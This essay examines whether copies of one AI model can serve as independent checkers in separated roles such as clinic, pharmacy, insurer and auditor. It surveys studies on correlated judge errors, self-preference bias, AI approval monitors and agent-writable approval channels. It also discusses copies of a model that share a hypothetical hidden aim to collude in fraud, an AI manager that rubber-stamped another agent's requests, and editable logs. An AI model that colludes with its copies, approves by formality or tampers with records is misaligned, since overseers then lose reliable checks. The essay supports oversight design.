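By this rough calculation, the worse judge would share fewer errors with the first judge. But it would also wrongly dispute nearly a third of all verdicts, and someone would have to settle each dispute. A second check can therefore be fairly independent and still take too much work to be practical.

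Correlated judges add less than the same number of independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues estimated how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to with the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. Ten judges built on small models had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent ones, and that using more than five judges brought almost no further benefit.

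### Do models go easy on their own work?

A judge that shares a false belief with the model it is judging will mark the mistake as correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models. In one example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored higher, 51% to 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. They also found that mistakes had become more alike as models became more capable, which fits the high correlation that Hossain and colleagues found among leading models a year later.

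A judge might also favour its own work because of its style. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, in tests on medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias, and judges favoured answers from their own model family about as much as their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persisted when judges had to mark against set criteria, and that it was stronger when a judge recognised the work as its own.

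Other researchers doubt that self-preference is so general. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early tests did not separate bias from quality, because a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers of equal quality and found that 8 of 20 models favoured their own, 9 marked their own down, and 3 showed no clear bias either way.

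In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), self-preference disappeared when authorship was hidden. But judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as someone else's, whether or not the label was true. Hiding authorship takes little effort, so it seems worth doing even if it sometimes helps only a little. It can't remove a false belief that the checkers share, though, and a model that judges its own style harshly may still miss its own factual mistakes.

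### Copies of one model as checkers

Two copies of a model don't always give the same answer, because each session involves some randomness and can approach the task differently. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, gave 20 data-analysis tasks to each of 106 AI agents built on nine models. Overall, 30% of the answers were wrong or missing. When two agents on the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs.

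This gives a rough estimate of ρ, if we count a wrong answer as a miss and assume that the paired agents were also wrong 30% of the time. Both must then have been wrong in about 20.5% of pairs, compared with 9% if they were independent, so ρ is about 0.55. A second copy would have been right on about a third of the tasks that the first got wrong, while an independent agent with the same error rate would have been right on 70% of them.

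Reviewing finished work differs from doing the task again, however, and a reviewer may also need to start without knowing how the work was produced. Sion and April tested this by having a model write small software services and tests for them. A fresh session of the same model then wrote its own tests from the specification, without seeing the code. The researchers had prepared versions of the services with 46 faults in all. On average, the original session's tests detected 85.1% of the faults, and the fresh session's detected 95.4%. Tests written the same way by another company's model detected 85.1%.

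The fresh session seems to have helped by testing different cases. The first session had handled some subtle cases correctly in its code but never tested them, so a later change could have broken them without any test failing. The other company's model may have been worse at writing tests, so the result doesn't mean that using a different model has no value. On one of the three services, the fresh session made no difference.

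*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a result more favourable to using different models. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by fresh sessions of that model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. In the mixed pair, the Claude review missed 62.7% of the errors, the GPT-5.4 review missed 57.3%, and both missed 43.3%, so the correlation between their misses (ρ) is about 0.31.

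But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also warns that the mixed pair's 56.7% was among the higher results from several possible pairings, and that nobody could check the same-model reviews against the original output.

### An AI checker in radiology

In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested an AI checker that could block a record before it took effect. Six AI agents wrote records for invented patients, such as notes on whether anyone had told the responsible doctor about an urgent finding. Of the 48 cases, 43 also had a second version with a plausible mistake in one document, such as a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

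Each agent did every task three times. The first time, it had only ordinary permissions. The second time, fixed rules also checked details such as whether a cited document was current and belonged to the right patient. The third time, an AI checker reviewed whatever passed the rules. If an entry was blocked, the agent could revise it.

| Safeguards | Tasks with a serious error | Change from permissions only, in percentage points (95% interval) |
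|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | |
| Rules | 16.7% | −2.8 (−6.1 to 0.5) |
| Rules and AI checker | 13.2% | −6.2 (−9.5 to −3.0) |

Adding the checker to the rules lowered the error rate by an average of 3.5 points (0.7 to 6.3) across the six agents, but the effect was too small to measure reliably for any one of them. About two-thirds of the blocked entries had been correct. The agents could revise their entries, so the unnecessary blocks didn't noticeably reduce the number of tasks completed properly, but in a hospital each one could take up someone's time.

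The checker was always Gemma-4-31B, a Google model that was also one of the six agents. To test whether that agent did worse with a copy of itself as checker, Eminovic and colleagues replaced the checker with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Serious errors fell by 2.1 points (interval for the change −10.0 to 5.9), which is not a clear gain, though the interval doesn't rule out a large one. When the researchers pooled these results with those of another agent whose checker they had also replaced, errors rose by 2.1 points (−4.3 to 8.4). The second agent had never had a copy of itself as checker, so the pooled figure mainly tests whether a larger checker works better.

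Even with both safeguards, 17.4% of the tasks with a misleading document ended in a serious error. The agents had usually read the misleading document, and 58% of the erroneous statements they wrote in these tasks cited it. The checker could read all the same documents. Eminovic and colleagues suspected that the remaining errors came from false content that looked well supported, which would explain why a larger checker didn't help.

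### When the evidence itself is wrong

A second reader of a false document may be no more able than the first to tell that it is false. Suppose a company has paid 1,000 invoices for laptops that never came. In 900 cases the file shows this, for example because it has no delivery note. In the other 100, someone has forged a note that matches the invoice. Each reader independently misses 10% of the 900 and all of the 100. A colleague who checks the storeroom misses 10% of each group, perhaps because she mistakes other laptops for the missing ones.

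| Checks | False payments missed |
|---|---|
| One reader of the file | 190 |
| Two readers | 109 |
| Ten readers | 100 |
| One reader and the colleague who visits the storeroom | 19 |

Any two readers' misses have a correlation of about 0.47, even though they think in entirely different ways. Replacing one reader with a different AI model wouldn't change this correlation, but giving one reader the storeroom's stock count would. Clark and Wilson had much the same reason for wanting different people to record different steps of a purchase: they wanted the books to match what actually happened.

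*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) states formally that no rule that reads only an agent's own log can distinguish an email the agent sent but didn't log from one it never sent. A mail gateway run by another team would have a record of the missing email. An agent also often writes the record of the approvals it receives, so reliable evidence that a person approved a payment has to come from a system outside the agent's control. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) finds that independent records matter more than the number of monitors that vote for a payment.

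*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) makes the philosophical version of this argument, that a system can detect and repair a new error only through live and sufficiently independent routes to the facts. A model might write that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead because numbers like that are common in such reports. A laboratory might write the same sentence after measuring the sample with a regularly calibrated instrument. Both statements could be true, but only the laboratory can find out if its statement is false.

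A written standard can also serve as separate evidence. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, had four AI systems review short programs, each with one planted fault. One program broke a rule about which diagnosis codes a hospital may list first. All four systems missed this fault in all five attempts, but an automatic test based on the published coding rules caught it. Another program swapped the fuel reserves required for jets and piston aircraft. Claude said every time that the swapped figures were correct, while Gemini caught the fault every time, so using a different model was enough in that case. The tests had an unfair advantage because whoever wrote them already knew where the faults were. Real specifications also omit some rules, and tests based on them can't check for those.

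Going back to the evidence may help even without a second checker. In Jiang and Colditz's study, agents that had inspected their data more often before choosing a method were less likely to get the next task wrong. The link held after adjusting for the model and the task, though the agents that inspected more may have differed in other ways.

But separate evidence is useful only if someone compares it with the rest. In the case of the collapsed lung, the file held both the department's own correct report and the letter naming the wrong side. With only ordinary permissions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the letter and still closed the task with a serious error. Eminovic and colleagues suggest flagging any statement that conflicts with another source and having a person confirm the record before the agent closes the task.

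## One AI model in roles that people must keep apart

A doctor sees a patient who has a chest infection and weak kidneys. An AI model drafts the prescription, and the doctor signs it. At the pharmacy, a copy of the same model checks the dose. Another copy reviews the claim for the insurer, and another works for an audit firm that examines a sample of the insurer's paid claims. Each copy runs in its own session.

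KFF's *The AI Arms Race in Administrative Health Care* (2026) reports that American clinics and hospitals already use AI to code and bill for treatment, and that insurers use it to review and refuse those bills. If four people did the jobs in this example, each might catch another's mistake, and a thief would have to recruit several of them. If four sessions of one AI model did the jobs instead, whether they gave the same protection would depend partly on how many people they count as.

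### What counts as one person

The drafters of rules on incompatible roles had no reason to decide whether two sessions of a model count as one person or two, and there are at least four possible answers. In the table below, one hospital company owns both the clinic and the pharmacy. The AI supplier is the company that trains the model or sells access to it.

| What counts as one person | How many "people" do the four jobs |
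|---|---|
| The session | Four |
| The firm that uses the model | Three (hospital company, insurer, audit firm) |
| The model | One |
| The AI supplier | One |

If the pharmacy gave some of the four jobs to a second model from the same supplier, one supplier would still provide the models for all four.

Existing rules mostly require separation between people or firms. When an American employer's health plan refuses a claim, the patient can appeal. Under federal regulations, the reviewer must be neither the person who refused the claim nor that person's subordinate, and must not defer to the refusal. If the refusal rested on a medical judgment, the reviewer must also consult a health professional who wasn't consulted the first time. An insurer could arguably comply with the wording of all these rules by having different employees each sign whatever the same model recommends.

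Software often enforces separation of duties between accounts rather than people. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system that controls which documents AI agents may rely on. In its stricter mode, not even a senior reviewer can approve a document they wrote. The system checks this centrally, so users can't get around it by tampering with the program on their own computers. But the same model could write a document in one session and approve it in another, as long as the sessions used separate accounts.

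Lawyers' rules treat a whole firm as one lawyer, and Brewer and Nash's restrictions follow the human user from one program to the next. Whether an arrangement is lawful can depend on the unit to which a rule applies. Suppose, for example, that the insurer uses a second model from the same supplier to hear appeals and changes nothing else.

| Rule | Session | Model | Firm | AI supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
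| Nobody may check a prescription they wrote (clinic and pharmacy) | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Nobody may hear an appeal against their own refusal (insurer) | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Nobody may audit their own work (insurer and audit firm) | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

Some of these answers are clearly wrong. Counting the firm as one person would stop health plans from hearing appeals themselves, even though federal regulations allow it. Counting each session as a person would let a company create as many "people" as it liked by opening more sessions.

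No single unit of separation works for every rule, because the protections fail in different ways. Secrets pass between sessions that share files or memory, whether or not they run the same model. A firm can profit from a verdict even if its software has no stake in it. Many of a model's mistakes come from its training, so two unrelated firms that use the same model can make the same mistakes. Fraud becomes easier when one party controls several roles, whether that party is an administrator, a firm or a supplier.

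### Does the separation dissolve?

ctoadvisor, in *Agentic Separation of duties*, warns companies that several agents on one platform may give only an illusion of checks and balances. New instructions, the post argues, don't change an agent's incentives or the way it thinks. Real separation would also need different models, and different owners with the authority to block a decision.

The same training can put the same fault in all four jobs. A supplier can change all four with one update, and an administrator at the hospital company can rewrite the instructions for both the clinic and the pharmacy. If agents approve one another's requests, approval may become a formality.

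On the other hand, a session earns no commission and has no career to protect. The insurer can block a session's access to the clinic's files, but it is harder to stop two colleagues from sharing information in conversation. A computer can log everything a session reads and writes, and an extra session costs far less than an extra pharmacist. The evidence mostly supports the critics on fraud and mistakes, and the defenders on money and confidentiality.

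### Approvals between copies

Suppose the clinic's owner wants to bill for drugs that no patient received. If the clinic's session can write prescriptions but can't record that the pharmacy has supplied a drug, he still needs that record from the pharmacy. Separate permissions preserve this much of the protection, whichever model is running.

*L3M* (2026), a design for running AI agents, relies on permissions of this kind. An agent can grant permissions to the agents it creates but never to itself. In one example, one agent builds a program but can't run it, and another runs it but can't change it. These limits hold even if an agent makes a mistake or an outsider tricks it. Some of the divisions are built in, but companies that use the design are free to ignore others, including the one between building and running a program.

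A company can also leave the final decision to ordinary software. In *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (2026), the model proposes actions, but fixed rules and separate checks determine whether the important ones go ahead. The check then works even if the model isn't trustworthy. The drawback is complexity, since answering one question in the worked example takes 27 exchanges between the system's parts.

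Giving a second session of the model permission to refuse does little if it doesn't refuse when it should. A con artist who has fooled a doctor must still fool the pharmacist, who may be suspicious of different things. If the clinic and the pharmacy use the same model, wording that fools the clinic's copy may well fool the pharmacy's.

#### A shopkeeper and its manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's offices run by Claudius, an agent based on one of the company's Claude models. Claudius had given away too many discounts and free items, so the company added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive. Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius, set targets and decided on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently.

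Cash approved about eight in nine of these requests and refused more than a hundred. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the full price. The shop started to make money, though Anthropic thought this might have been in spite of Cash.

The two agents also missed the same legal problem. An employee asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price changed. A 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. Another employee pointed this out, and Cash cancelled the plan.

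Anthropic attributed the agents' shared weaknesses to their being the same model. That is plausible, but the shop never had a manager built on a different model to compare Cash with. A human manager might have had the same weaknesses, since many approve most of what they are asked to and few would know the law on onions. Anthropic also suspected that many of the problems came from training the model to be helpful, and another supplier's model might have had similar training.

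A third agent, which made custom clothing and gifts, was more successful. The company thought this was partly because it had a clearly separate job and left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drinks. So splitting up a job may help copies of one model do it better even when it doesn't make them stricter with each other. Fixed procedures also helped, such as having Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

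#### Who can write the approval

An approval is a weaker check if the agent that needs it can influence the message that grants it. *Context Kubernetes* (2026) surveyed commercial systems for running agents, including ones from Microsoft and Google, and found none that required approvals to arrive through a channel the agent could neither read nor write to. At least one ran the agent's permission rules outside the agent's own code, but the user's confirmation still came through the same connection the agent was using.

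In the medical example, the pharmacy's system should therefore send its approval of a prescription directly to the insurer. If the clinic's session relays the approval, the insurer has to rely on the clinic's claim that the pharmacy gave it.

It also matters whether the approving agent can see earlier conclusions. Song describes an earlier pilot in which three agents built on one model acted as worker, verifier and director. The later agents could see the earlier ones' conclusions and always agreed with them. This was only a pilot, but the agents behaved like the nurse who agrees to 5 ml because her colleague has just said 5 ml.

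#### If every copy had the same hidden aim

Needing accomplices deters fraud only if they are hard to find. Suppose a false claim needs help from one person each at the clinic, the pharmacy and the insurer, and 1 person in 100 would help. If the three people are unconnected, the chance that all of them would help is 1 in a million.

Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 100 chance that training has given the model a hidden aim that false claims would serve. If one copy has this aim, they all do, so the chance that all three would help is 1 in 100, or ten thousand times higher. Choosing the sessions at random doesn't reduce this chance. The copies might also cooperate without needing to check whether the others were willing.

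The 1 in 100 is invented, and the calculation isn't evidence that any model has such an aim. Shared training could just as well make every copy refuse to commit fraud, and the model would then be safer than three people chosen at random. To find out whether a model has a hidden aim, researchers have to test it, for example by giving it a chance to commit fraud when nobody seems to be watching. Cash's generosity in the shop isn't evidence of a hidden aim, since the staff could see it and the wish to please customers explains it well enough.

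A company that can't rule out a hidden aim in its AI model can limit the damage by giving one of the essential roles to a person or ordinary software. A model from another supplier might also help, if its training hasn't given it a similar aim.

The supplier is a simpler worry because it can change every copy of the model, even if no copy has an aim of its own. Sandhu wanted the programs that prepare, approve and issue a cheque to have no programmer in common. When one model does all three jobs, anyone who can alter it has the kind of control over all three that Sandhu wanted to prevent.

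### No commission, but instructions

The model that drafts the prescription earns nothing from an expensive drug, unlike the Swiss doctors who kept a share of the price. It also won't lose a promotion by refusing a claim. These are advantages, but the hospital company still profits from expensive drugs and the insurer from refusals. Each also writes the model's instructions for its own sessions.

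In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) showed how much a model's assigned role can change its advice. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model, the case of a fairly short 14-year-old boy with no known disorder, whose growth hormone level counted as low in the United States but normal in many other countries. They told it to take the view of the doctor, the insurer or the boy's parents. As a hormone specialist, it recommended treatment. As the insurer's representative, it gave scientific reasons for refusing to pay, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions*.

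This was a demonstration with one patient and a model that is now old, so it can't show how often a role changes the answer. The facts also left room for disagreement, as Yu and colleagues intended. A model that can argue for either side, as lawyers do, may even be useful in a dispute. But the patient expects the insurer's reviewer to judge the claim, not to argue against it. Like the fixed-fee agents in the company-sales experiment, an AI session may favour the side its instructions assign it, even though it earns no fee.

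#### One model for buyer and seller

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) put Claude on both sides of real sales. The company gave each of 69 employees $100 to spend, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's Claude agent then advertised, haggled and agreed prices with the other agents, and nobody could step in. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

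The company ran three more markets with the same people and goods, though no goods changed hands in those. In two of the four markets, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Extra price when Opus sold an item instead of Haiku | $2.68 |
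| Saving when Opus bought an item instead of Haiku | $2.45 |
| Median price of an item | $12.00 |
| Fairness of deals made by Opus (4 is fair to both sides) | 4.05 |
| Fairness of deals made by Haiku | 4.06 |

The fairness ratings are a poor test of how well an agent served its client, because people represented by Haiku got clearly worse prices but rated their deals as just as fair. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that one model can serve both sides well. The experiment had no human negotiators or models from other suppliers, so it can't show whether either side would have done better with an agent unrelated to the other's. The participants also worked for the model's maker and had little at stake.

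The price differences suggest that sharing a model has one advantage, since neither side has the better negotiator. If the insurer bought a stronger model than the clinic's, the clinic might lose more disputes without noticing. Of the 28 employees who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the bundle of goods that Haiku got them.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. If this holds more widely, a client who tells a session to fight hard may get much the same result as one who asks it to be nice. That would be a worrying weakness in an advocate, though it may show more clearly in settings other than small sales between colleagues.

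A model can also serve its own side badly when that side has an advantage. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) describes car negotiations in which the same model, Qwen3-235B, played both buyer and seller. When the seller had extra information, the buyer did much better, while the seller gained nothing or did worse. DeepSeek-R1 produced the same result. In one exchange, the buyer offered a larger down payment if the seller would credit $7,000 for the buyer's old car. The seller replied by adding free accessories and asking to put the credit back at $5,000. Each offer made sense by itself, but the two agents were working on different trades and got no closer to a deal.

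This looks more like poor strategy than disloyalty. It still matters for the four jobs, because people often defend opposed roles by arguing that each side will make the best case for itself. If an insurer and a clinic both use a weak negotiator, they may fail to reach a settlement that would suit both.

#### Favouring a familiar style

A reviewer with no money at stake can still prefer one party's work. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), three models each screened imaginary job applicants in 24 occupations. Ten applicants competed for four interviews. Five had a summary written by a human, and five had an AI version of such a summary. Although the content was the same, the models favoured the AI-written versions. According to the paper, employers could overlook good candidates who use the wrong AI tool, or none.

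An insurer's session might likewise favor a claim drafted by the same model over one typed by a doctor. But test results differ on how general self-preference is, and the hiring simulation did not involve applying fixed rules on what an insurance policy covers. If the bias carries over to insurance claims, its effects would resemble those of a financial stake, because clinics would have a reason to buy whichever model the insurer used.

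### Secrets that a session can forget

A new AI session can start without any earlier client's confidential information, unlike a lawyer taking on a new client. The insurer can use one session to read a hospital's confidential prices and another to read a rival hospital's, without sharing information between them. Under Brewer and Nash's rules, a firm with files on five car makers needed at least five analysts, but with AI it only has to open five sessions.

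Sharing storage can do a lot of harm here, even though sharing a model does little. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* lists three ways information can escape even when a system's parts are separate: through what the company sends to a model on someone else's computers, memory that lasts between sessions, and the system's records of its own operation. The model's supplier might hold text from the clinic, the pharmacy, the insurer and the auditor. If it trained the next version of the model on that text, the new model could repeat some of it in any of the four jobs.

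An information barrier between sessions has to cover everything that remains after a session ends. A firm could give each client its own memory and delete it when the work is finished. Sandhu's labels did something similar for programs, but he also kept a permanent record of what the human user had read. A firm would still need that record for anyone who reads the AI's answers, though not for a session with no lasting memory.

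#### Rehearsing with the reviewer

A shared model does reveal how the reviewer tends to judge, which a human reviewer can keep private. If the insurer uses a model that anyone can rent, the clinic can try fifty versions of a letter on another copy and send the one that does best. It couldn't test drafts this way on the insurer's own doctor.

This would work only if copies judge alike, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 medical dilemmas in which both options were reasonable, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against his will. They put each one to 12 models ten times. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. The 25 doctors were much more divided, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option.

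Models can also write for a particular reader. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), three models wrote letters asking insurers to approve a treatment in advance. All three averaged above 97% of the available marks across 45 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, mainly because it was better at anticipating an insurer's reasons for refusing, such as that the patient hadn't tried a cheaper drug first.

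Neither experiment tested whether a clinic can win more claims by rehearsing with the insurer's model. The insurer's private instructions would make its copy of the model harder to predict, as the change in GPT-4's answer about the short boy suggests. The insurer could also require evidence that better wording can't supply, such as a test result sent directly by the laboratory. Some rehearsal might be harmless, if it only reminded the clinic to include a missing document.

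#### When the barrier hides too much

Keeping files apart can also deprive a reviewer of information it needs. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) gives the invented example of a patient with chest discomfort whose doctor wants a scan to rule out the serious causes. The insurer pays for the scan if the patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is at least 2%. The risk based on an AI system's full list of possible diagnoses is 5.57%, so the insurer should pay.

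But the request form may carry only the codes for the most likely explanations, acid reflux and muscle pain. Together they account for 70% of the probability, but most of the danger lies in the other 30%. A session given only the codes could refuse a scan that it would have approved with the full list. The insurer needs to know the clinic's doubts about the diagnosis, though not its private notes on how to word the claim. Opening a new session doesn't determine which files should cross the barrier, so somebody has to decide that.

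### The same wrong dose in every job

The patient with weak kidneys needs half the usual dose of her antibiotic, because her body clears it slowly. Suppose the model has wrongly learned that patients like her can take the full dose. It drafts a prescription for that dose, and the pharmacy's copy approves it. The insurer's copy pays the claim because the drug and dose look ordinary. If the claim is audited, the auditor's copy finds nothing wrong. Together, the four sessions protect the patient little more than one would.

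The mistake would also reach other clinics. Suppose 1,000 clinics treat such patients and each has a 1 in 100 chance of holding the wrong belief. If the clinics are independent, about ten will get the dose wrong, and pharmacists elsewhere may notice that those ten prescribe differently from the rest. If all 1,000 rely on one model that has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, probably none will make the mistake, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that they all will. On average, ten clinics get the dose wrong either way. But when all of them are wrong, no clinic prescribes differently, so nobody sees anything unusual.

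A fault that every copy shares is easier to fix once someone has found it. A hospital can test one copy on 10,000 prescriptions with known errors, and the results will largely apply to the others. The same test would exhaust a human pharmacist and reveal little about her colleagues. The supplier could then correct every copy with one update, though the update might also introduce a new fault into all of them.

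The loss of variety also affects decisions that have no single right answer. A patient who doesn't like her doctor's advice can ask another doctor, and among the 25 doctors Chandak and colleagues surveyed, she would often have heard a different answer. If both doctors pass on the same model's answer, she will probably get the same advice twice. Different models differed considerably in what they valued, and most fell within the range of the doctors' views, so strange values are a smaller problem than one model applying the same values to everybody.

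#### What a new session adds

Using a separate session can at least keep the model from treating the work as its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) also found that models go easier on work presented as theirs, and the effect seemed stronger for poor work, where a reviewer most needs to be strict. Letting the models reason more didn't remove the effect. When models judged essays, it was larger if the essay appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation. The pharmacy should therefore give its session the prescription and the patient's records, but not the conversation that produced the prescription or any note of which model drafted it.

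How much this helps is less certain. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song argued that AI work should be reviewed in a different session, just as human work should be reviewed by a different person. The first results supported this. In Song's reanalysis of the data later that year, reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% on a measure that combines errors found and false alarms avoided, compared with 27.1% for reviews in the original session. That difference could easily be due to chance. The two kinds of review also differed in whether the reviewer could see the original request.

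Two copies of one model notice some different errors. In Song's data, the errors found by two separate sessions of one model overlapped by 52.2%, compared with 37% to 46% for sessions of different models. A copy at the pharmacy is therefore somewhat useful, especially against slips such as misreading a number. It is much less useful against a false belief about kidneys, which every session would share.

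#### Are the logs complete?

A system can record every document that an AI model opens during a session, whereas nobody knows exactly which parts of a prescription a pharmacist read. An auditor could then check whether the pharmacy's copy of the model ever opened the kidney test.

However, logs are only as reliable as the system that writes them. Song audited the records of 900 review sessions before publishing the later results. The 540 reviews by other suppliers' models each had a timestamp, a duration and the name of the requested model. The other 360 were by the model that had produced the work, and a host session had copied their results into files without keeping the original output. In several batches, all 30 files had the same timestamp. In one batch, 92% of the descriptions of errors appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, so nobody could confirm that the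 reviewers had written them, and Song left that batch out.

Nothing suggests anyone intended to deceive. But this was a small research project whose author was checking carefully, and a busy insurer might never check. As with approvals, the auditor can rely on the pharmacy's log only if the session can't edit it.

#### Checking every claim

Auditors sample claims because having people examine every one is expensive. Suppose an insurer pays a million claims a year, of which 1,000 are false. An auditor who examines one claim in 100 will see about ten of the false ones. With AI, the audit firm could afford to examine every claim.

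That would be a large improvement, but it would produce many false alarms. If the model wrongly flags 1% of the honest claims, someone has to deal with 9,990 false alarms. False claims backed by convincing forgeries would still get through.

Having the same session look again may only make this worse. In an earlier experiment that Song describes, another round of review produced 62% more false alarms and found no additional real errors. The audit firm would probably do better to spend the money asking patients whether they received the drug, or getting the kidney tests from the laboratory and comparing them with the doses using a published table.

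## The AI supplier's interests and the rules for AI in separated roles

An AI model earns no commission, but its supplier has revenue to protect and can shape the model's advice through training. Companies that use the model can also shape its advice through their instructions. If the hospital company instructed the pharmacy's session to recommend the hospital's own brand of painkiller, a patient would see the recommendation but not the instruction.

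Something similar has already happened with much simpler software. Practice Fusion, which supplied electronic health records software to American doctors' offices, admitted in 2020 that it had taken kickbacks from an opioid maker. According to the US Justice Department, the drug company paid nearly $1 million for an on-screen alert meant to get doctors to prescribe more long-acting opioids. Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. A doctor who refused every gift from the drug company's sales staff might still have followed the alert, since it looked like neutral medical advice.

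An AI supplier's employees can also change a model's instructions to favour a particular interest. In February 2025, users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee who had added it without asking. After another unauthorised change that May, xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process, and promised that employees would no longer be able to change the instructions without review. Letting one employee change every user's chatbot without review creates the same weakness as letting a buyer sign for her own deliveries.

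Advertising is a more ordinary source of conflict. When OpenAI introduced advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, it promised to label them, keep them apart from the answers and not let them influence the answers. Users have to take the last promise on trust, because they can't see what the chatbot would have answered if the company had no advertisers.

### A duty of loyalty

AI agents give companies more opportunities for this kind of influence, because agents buy things and fill in forms as well as answering questions. *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), describes how a company could steer an agent towards its own or its partners' products and away from competitors'. The company could also use what the agent learns about a customer for advertising or product design. In one of the brief's examples,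 a travel-booking agent reserves an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews.

Their main example of a real product is Amazon's "Buy for Me", an agent introduced in April 2025 that buys from other websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. A year later Amazon combined it with an assistant that draws on the shopper's purchase history. Amazon gains if people stay in the app and buy from its advertisers, and it doesn't tell shoppers how the assistant weighs Amazon's products against others. So Amazon has an incentive to steer shoppers, but the example isn't evidence that it does. Finding out would require comparing the agent's choices with those of an adviser who had nothing to gain.

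Genasci Smith and colleagues say that AI companies have no specific duty to disclose such conflicts and no standard way of doing it, although American guidelines on endorsements should in theory apply to agents. They don't think disclosure would be enough. A customer needs time, skill and an alternative to make use of a disclosure. Someone who delegates a purchase may never see the options that the agent rejected, whereas the estimators in the coin-jar experiment could at least glance at the jar, and they still discounted biased advice too little.

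The brief therefore proposes a legal duty of loyalty, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. The duty would fall on the companies that train and operate the agent. An AI agent isn't a legal person and has no assets with which to pay damages. Courts probably wouldn't impose the duty on the companies under existing law either, because the law of agency requires the principal to control the agent directly. Congress would have to create it, with at least four obligations:

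- Companies must disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
- They must not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
- They may use the data an agent gathers only for the user's task, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- They must get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

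The duty would apply only while an agent acts on a user's behalf, and it would start in sectors such as health care and finance. Private lawsuits wouldn't enforce it well, because victims would rarely notice a breach and each would lose little, so Genasci Smith and colleagues also want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which he proposed in June 2026 and which was still a discussion draft in August, would require agent providers to register with the FTC and would ban agents from benefiting their providers at users' expense.

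A duty of this kind would reduce the adviser's stake in the advice, as the ban on doctors selling drugs does. Suppliers would lose some income from referrals and advertising, and might charge users more to make up for it. But the duty fits separated roles badly. It protects the user, so when an insurer uses the model to review a patient's claim, it protects the insurer and not the patient. A supplier whose model served both the clinic and the insurer would also owe loyalty to both, and a law firm in that position would usually have to turn one of them away. If suppliers go on serving both sides, the duty can at most require them not to favour themselves over their customers, or one customer over another.

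### When an auditor and its client use the same model

A company may now prepare its accounts with the same AI model that its auditor uses to check them. *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance* (isaacobannon, 2026) reports that companies have started to use AI in the estimates and judgments that external auditors review. In Britain, the use of AI in corporate reporting is growing but uneven, according to *FRC study finds cautious, uneven use of AI in UK corporate reporting* (Umesh, 2026). Auditors are also adopting AI. *How EY embedded AI agents into its audit operations* (ICAEW, 2026) reports that EY, one of the four largest audit firms, has introduced AI agents across its audits worldwide.

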